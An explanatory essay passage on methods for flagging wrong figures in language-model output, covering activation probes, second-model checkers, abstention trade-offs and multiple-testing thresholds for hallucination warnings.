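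Rewording the question might expose other wrong numbers. *HACK* (2025) examines cases in which a model reliably answers a direct question correctly but gives a wrong answer with high certainty when the prompt is worded differently. Asking the reworded prompt ten times would not reveal that the model can also produce the right answer.

A different model can help more. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore added a probe on a second model that reads the first model's answer. In one test with a much larger second model, the best results came from ignoring the first model's activations entirely. In that case, the method uses a more capable model as a checker instead of measuring the first model's uncertainty.

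### Choosing which figures to look up

Supporters of these methods can reply that a warning can be useful without proving a figure wrong. Gabriel and Wang present their method as a first step that takes little computation and can trigger a search or human review, not as a guarantee of correctness.

Suppose a report contains 100 figures, 20 of them wrong, and a probe works as well as the LoRA probe did on long factual answers. The probe would flag about 14 of the wrong figures and 8 of the correct ones. An editor who checked only those 22 would find most of the errors, but about 6 of the 78 unflagged figures would still be wrong.

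Looking up flagged figures is also better than blocking them. Obeso and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B stop and abstain on SimpleQA whenever a probe's score passed a threshold. Wrong answers fell from about 55% of all questions to 9%, but correct answers fell from 21% to 10%. A search could have confirmed many of the correct answers that the probe blocked.

The warning threshold determines how many figures someone must look up. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) set it by comparing a new answer's warning score with the scores of questions the model is known to answer correctly. If 3 of 99 such questions score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is (1 + 3)/(1 + 99), or 0.04. Their method combines several warning scores in this way while keeping the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit. It does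 not limit the share of wrong figures that pass without a warning, so an editor would still need to look up any figure that could do serious harm, such as a drug dose.
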